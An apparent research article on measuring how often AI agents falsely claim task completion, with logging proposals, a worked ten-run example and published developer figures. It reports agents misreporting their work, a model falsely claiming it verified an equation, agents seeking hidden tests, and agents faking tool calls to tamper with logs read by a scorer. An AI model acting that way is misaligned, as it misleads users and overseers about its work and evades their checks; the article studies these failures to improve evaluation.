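Four more fields would help explain why the agent made a false claim. For the same run, they might read:

- First step at which the goal was met: never
- Refused stops: none
- Checks after the last attempted change: none (the refund tool returned an error at step 11, and the agent didn't reread the order)
- Saved state: the conversation, the database and the step counter at step 12

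A run should log the first step at which the goal was met. To find that step, the harness has to run the verifier after every action. It should use a copy of the environment so that the agent can't see the result. Readers can then distinguish an agent that never issued the refund from one that issued it and then broke something else.

Each refused stop needs its own status and message, since a run that eventually passes can contain several false claims.

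Software can often find an agent's checks in its tool calls without using a model as a judge. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* did this for file reviews by searching the tools' output for lines that appeared in only one file. The researchers also had to collect the work of subagents, the agents to which the main agent delegates parts of the job. Claude Sonnet 5 used subagents in 61 of its 100 runs. If a log leaves out their work, any checks they made will appear not to have happened.

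A final message can't replace the saved state, even when the agent is honest. In ImpasseBench, requests for help almost always named the obstacle and the help needed. But according to a judge model, 35.7% of them only partly described what the agent had done and tested, which is what the next person needs to know.

### Ten runs, counted

Suppose the shop logs ten runs. Run 4 is the one above.

| Run | Ended by | Steps left | What the agent reported | Verdict at the end | Goal first met |
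|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agent | 20 | Refund done | Pass | Step 8 |
| 2 | Agent | 17 | Refund done | Pass | Step 11 |
| 3 | Agent | 9 | Refund done | Pass | Step 19 |
| 4 | Agent | 18 | Refund done | Fail | Never |
| 5 | Agent | 22 | Couldn't issue the refund | Fail | Never |
| 6 | Agent | 6 | Refund done | Fail | Step 14 |
| 7 | Agent | 11 | Couldn't issue the refund | Fail | Never |
| 8 | Agent | 15 | "Thank you for contacting us" | Fail | Never |
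| 9 | Step limit | 0 | Nothing | Fail | Never |
| 10 | Step limit | 0 | Nothing | Pass | Step 28 |

In run 6, the agent issued the right refund at step 14 and then changed another customer's order by mistake. In run 10, it issued the refund and was still rereading the order when it ran out of steps.

The verified success rate is 40%. The agent falsely claimed completion in runs 4 and 6, honestly reported failure in runs 5 and 7, and hit a limit in runs 9 and 10. In run 10, it reached the goal but never reported it. Run 8 failed without a clear claim either way.

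A benchmark could print these results beside its success rate in a small table:

| How the run ended | Passed | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Agent claimed completion | 3 | 2 |
| Agent reported failure | 0 | 2 |
| Agent stopped without a clear claim | 0 | 1 |
| Harness ended the run at a limit | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 4 | 6 |

Readers could then choose their own denominator. The two false claims are 20% of the runs, 33% of the failures and 40% of the completion claims. Readers could also see from the counts that ten runs give only a rough estimate. The 95% confidence interval for the share of all runs with a false claim is about 3% to 56%.

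If agents can make a statement after reaching the limit, as in BABA-Bench, the table's last row has to be split by what they said. If the harness can refuse to let an agent stop, the table should also give the total number of false claims, including those in runs that later passed.

### Would the agent have succeeded if it had continued?

The table shows that the agent in run 4 stopped with a false claim, but not whether it could have done the task. A continuation test could help answer this. In this test, the harness restores the saved state, turns off the stop action and lets the agent use its remaining 18 steps. The verifier then checks the result.

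The agent needs a message explaining why the run is still going, such as "You have 18 steps left. Please continue." The message shouldn't mention that the work failed, because the agent would then be acting on the verifier's result.

One continuation proves little, since the same agent can act differently each time. Suppose the researchers continue each failed run ten times. Run 4 succeeds in eight of the continuations, usually because the agent rereads the order and asks the manager for approval. Run 7 never succeeds. The agent in run 4 probably stopped too soon, while the agent in run 7 seems to have been right to report failure. The agent in run 7 might still have succeeded with more steps or from a different starting point, so the test measures only whether an agent can finish from that state in that number of steps.

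The two results also need different remedies. Refusing to let the agent stop would probably have helped in run 4, but in run 7 it would have wasted 11 steps and perhaps pushed the agent into a bad workaround.

Researchers should continue successful runs as well, because agents sometimes spoil finished work. Let SR be the verified success rate, S the share of runs that the agent ended and that passed, and E the share that the agent ended and that failed. If continuing rescues a share r of those failures and spoils a share d of those successes, then

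success rate after continuation = SR + rE − dS

Suppose that in 1,000 runs, the agent ends 400 successfully and 450 unsuccessfully, and the other 150 fail at the limit. If making the agent continue after it stops turns 20% of the 450 failures into successes and 5% of the 400 successes into failures, the number of successes rises to 400 + 90 − 20 = 470. Stopping when it did therefore lowered the agent's success rate by 7 percentage points. The remaining 530 failures have other causes, such as inability, too small a budget or a faulty verifier.

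A rescued run may also have succeeded only because the agent got a second chance. To check, the researchers could give the agent a fresh start on the same task with only 18 steps. If it succeeds just as often, the saved work made no difference.

Some published experiments come close to this test. Zhang and colleagues made agents continue after their first stop, but told all of them that the task was incomplete. Cole and colleagues allowed an extra hour on finished work, but in a new run.

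Chen, Zhao and colleagues instead changed the environment by removing the fault that had blocked the agent, then measured task success. On tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a Qwen model succeeded 7.6% of the time alone and 21.8% of the time when a monitor detected signs of a lasting fault and prompted it to review its remaining work. Part of the failure was therefore avoidable, but the result doesn't show how often agents stop too soon on ordinary tasks.

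Restoring a run can be difficult because an agent's tool calls change things outside the conversation, as OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 (its safety report on the model) explains. To replay coding sessions, OpenAI used another model to simulate the tools, and gave that model the code as it stood at the time and a record of earlier calls and responses.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports how realistic such replays were. OpenAI took 54,218 internal coding tasks, removed the final turn from each conversation and had the model write a new one. A judge model then compared each new version with the original and mistook the new one for the original 42.6% of the time. A judge that couldn't tell them apart would do so about 50% of the time.

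A benchmark that runs on its own virtual computer can avoid the simulation by copying the whole machine, but one that uses live websites can't, because the sites may have changed by the time anyone resumes the run.

### What do existing logs keep?

Several tools already store much of the minimal record. Inspect records which limit, if any, ended a run, along with the messages and the score. SWE-agent, which runs language models on software repairs, stores an exit status. If the agent exceeds its cost limit, SWE-agent tries to submit whatever patch exists and records "submitted (exit_cost)". Anyone who assumes the agent chose to stop whenever the status contains "submitted" will therefore include some runs that a limit ended.

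Harbor, the common harness that Shi and colleagues used, defines a task by its instruction, environment, tests and reference solution. None of these contains the agent's claim, so anyone counting false claims has to get it from the run's log. Shi and colleagues released the full logs of about 300,000 runs, covering eight models and 54 benchmarks. Researchers could use them to fill in the proposed table for many benchmarks without rerunning any agents. Adding a standard status field to Harbor could also make future counts much easier.

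With a full log, a researcher can usually recover who ended the run, the final message and any checks after the last change. Advani got the counts for τ²-bench and AppWorld this way, from published runs. A researcher may also be able to find when the agent first met the goal by repeating its actions in a fresh environment and running the verifier after each one, but only if the environment responds the same way every time.

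Other information can't be recovered later. If a team published only patches and scores and deleted its logs, it can't find out what its agents claimed, because running them again would produce new claims. Nobody can continue the original run if the developer has withdrawn the model, or if the state wasn't saved and the environment has changed. Logs also don't include beliefs the agent never expressed, though a forecast at submission would have recorded one.

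### What do developers publish?

Anthropic and OpenAI both publish figures on false claims by their models, but they measure different things. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 5 defines a false completion claim as "claiming a task is complete, successful, or verified when it is not". An investigator model put Sonnet 5 through about 2,900 simulated sessions, and a judge model scored its behaviour. Sonnet 5 did better than its predecessor, Sonnet 4.6.

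The judge assessed nearly every session for every kind of bad behaviour, including sessions where a false completion claim was unlikely to come up, so the score isn't a share of failed runs. Anthropic therefore says such scores are mainly useful for comparing models.

Anthropic's later card for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports fewer false completion claims than for earlier models, in a similar but larger test. It also reports how often a classifier flagged training episodes in which the model's final report contradicted what it had done. On a shared set of training environments, the rate was 0.59% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.18% for Mythos 5.1.

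These rates are low partly because Anthropic designed the classifier to flag only clear cases. They are also shares of all episodes, not just of failed ones.

Three figures for Claude Fable 5 show how much the choice of test matters:

| Test | What the figure counts | Claude Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's training classifier | Reports that clearly contradict the work, as a share of all training episodes | 0.20% |
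| Summaries of failed coding sessions | Dishonest summaries | 4.6% |
| OverclaimBench | False claims of a complete review, as a share of all runs | 39% |

The middle figure comes from a company blog's summary of Anthropic's Fable 5 card (Digital Applied, 2026). When asked to summarize coding sessions in which tests failed and features were missing, Sonnet 4.6 wrote dishonest summaries 65.2% of the time. Of the three figures, this is the closest to the share of failures that an agent reports as successes, because every session contained unfinished work.

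OverclaimBench gives a much higher figure because its reviews are deliberately demanding. All three figures could be accurate, but none is the rate an ordinary user should expect.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 card forecasts how often the model will misrepresent completed work in ChatGPT. OpenAI replayed earlier conversations with the new model and found about 30% fewer such cases than with GPT-5.5. The forecast is uncertain because, when OpenAI tested the method on GPT-5.5, the simulated rates of different behaviours typically differed from the real ones by a factor of 1.5. This error is slightly larger than the predicted change, although some of it should cancel out when both models are simulated.

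The same card mentions "overclaiming success" as a low-severity problem in coding work, but one of its examples is fairly serious. GPT-5.6 Sol edited an internal research draft to say it had computed and verified an equation, although it knew it hadn't.

OpenAI's newer card, for GPT-6 Astra, compares how often that model and GPT-5.6 Sol gave misleading final reports in coding tasks selected to provoke them. Misleading reports include false statements about completed actions and about checking the work. With both models at maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol misrepresented its work four times as often as GPT-6 Astra. In another test, where the search tool was unavailable, GPT-5.6 Sol failed to mention this ten times as often as GPT-6 Astra.

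OpenAI ran these two tests without the standard instructions it uses in its products to discourage such deception, so the rates in those products should be lower. The comparison is still good evidence that the newer model misreports less under the same conditions. But neither developer's figures can fill in the proposed table, which needs to show how each run ended, what the agent claimed and the verdict.

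### What would the extra logging cost?

Storing the text costs little compared with running the agents. Shi and colleagues' runs cost more than $300,000 in computing, or about a dollar each. They used 226 billion tokens, or about 700,000 per run, which is less than 3 megabytes of text at roughly four characters per token. The logs should be smaller still, because agents reread earlier text at every step and the token total counts it each time.

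Saved states can take far more space. If each one took a gigabyte, 300,000 runs would need 300 terabytes. Benchmark developers could reduce this by saving only the files that changed and deleting the states of runs they don't plan to continue.

Detailed verdicts may also reveal hidden tests. An entry such as "expected 14 calendar events, found 8" would help an agent that could read it. In the training environments that Mythos 5.1 shared with other recent models, Anthropic's classifier flagged attempts to obtain answers, reference solutions or hidden tests in roughly 20% to 28% of episodes. Few of these attempts earned a reward, but the harness should still store verdicts where the agent can't read them.

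The agent shouldn't be able to edit the log either. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* cites an investigation by METR, an AI evaluation group, into an incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Some agents expected a scorer to read their logs and tried ways to tamper with them. At least 96 of about 1,300 logs showed clear evidence of faked tool calls.

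Publishing full logs also risks letting later models train on the solutions in them. A benchmark with secret tasks could publish only the table of counts and let outside researchers check the logs privately.

Labelling takes the most human time. Two people sorted 200 of Shi and colleagues' failed runs into 12 kinds of failure and agreed only moderately well (kappa 0.66). A model's labels matched the humans' agreed labels less well (kappa 0.51). Sorting messages into "done", "not done" and "unclear" should be easier, and models are better at that than at judging whether the work succeeded.

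To count false claims, someone also has to read the messages, but only those in failed runs. In the example with 1,000 runs, the agent itself ended 450 of the failed runs. At a minute per message, one person could label them in seven and a half hours. A required status field would save most of that time, though someone should still compare a sample of statuses with the messages, because the two can disagree.
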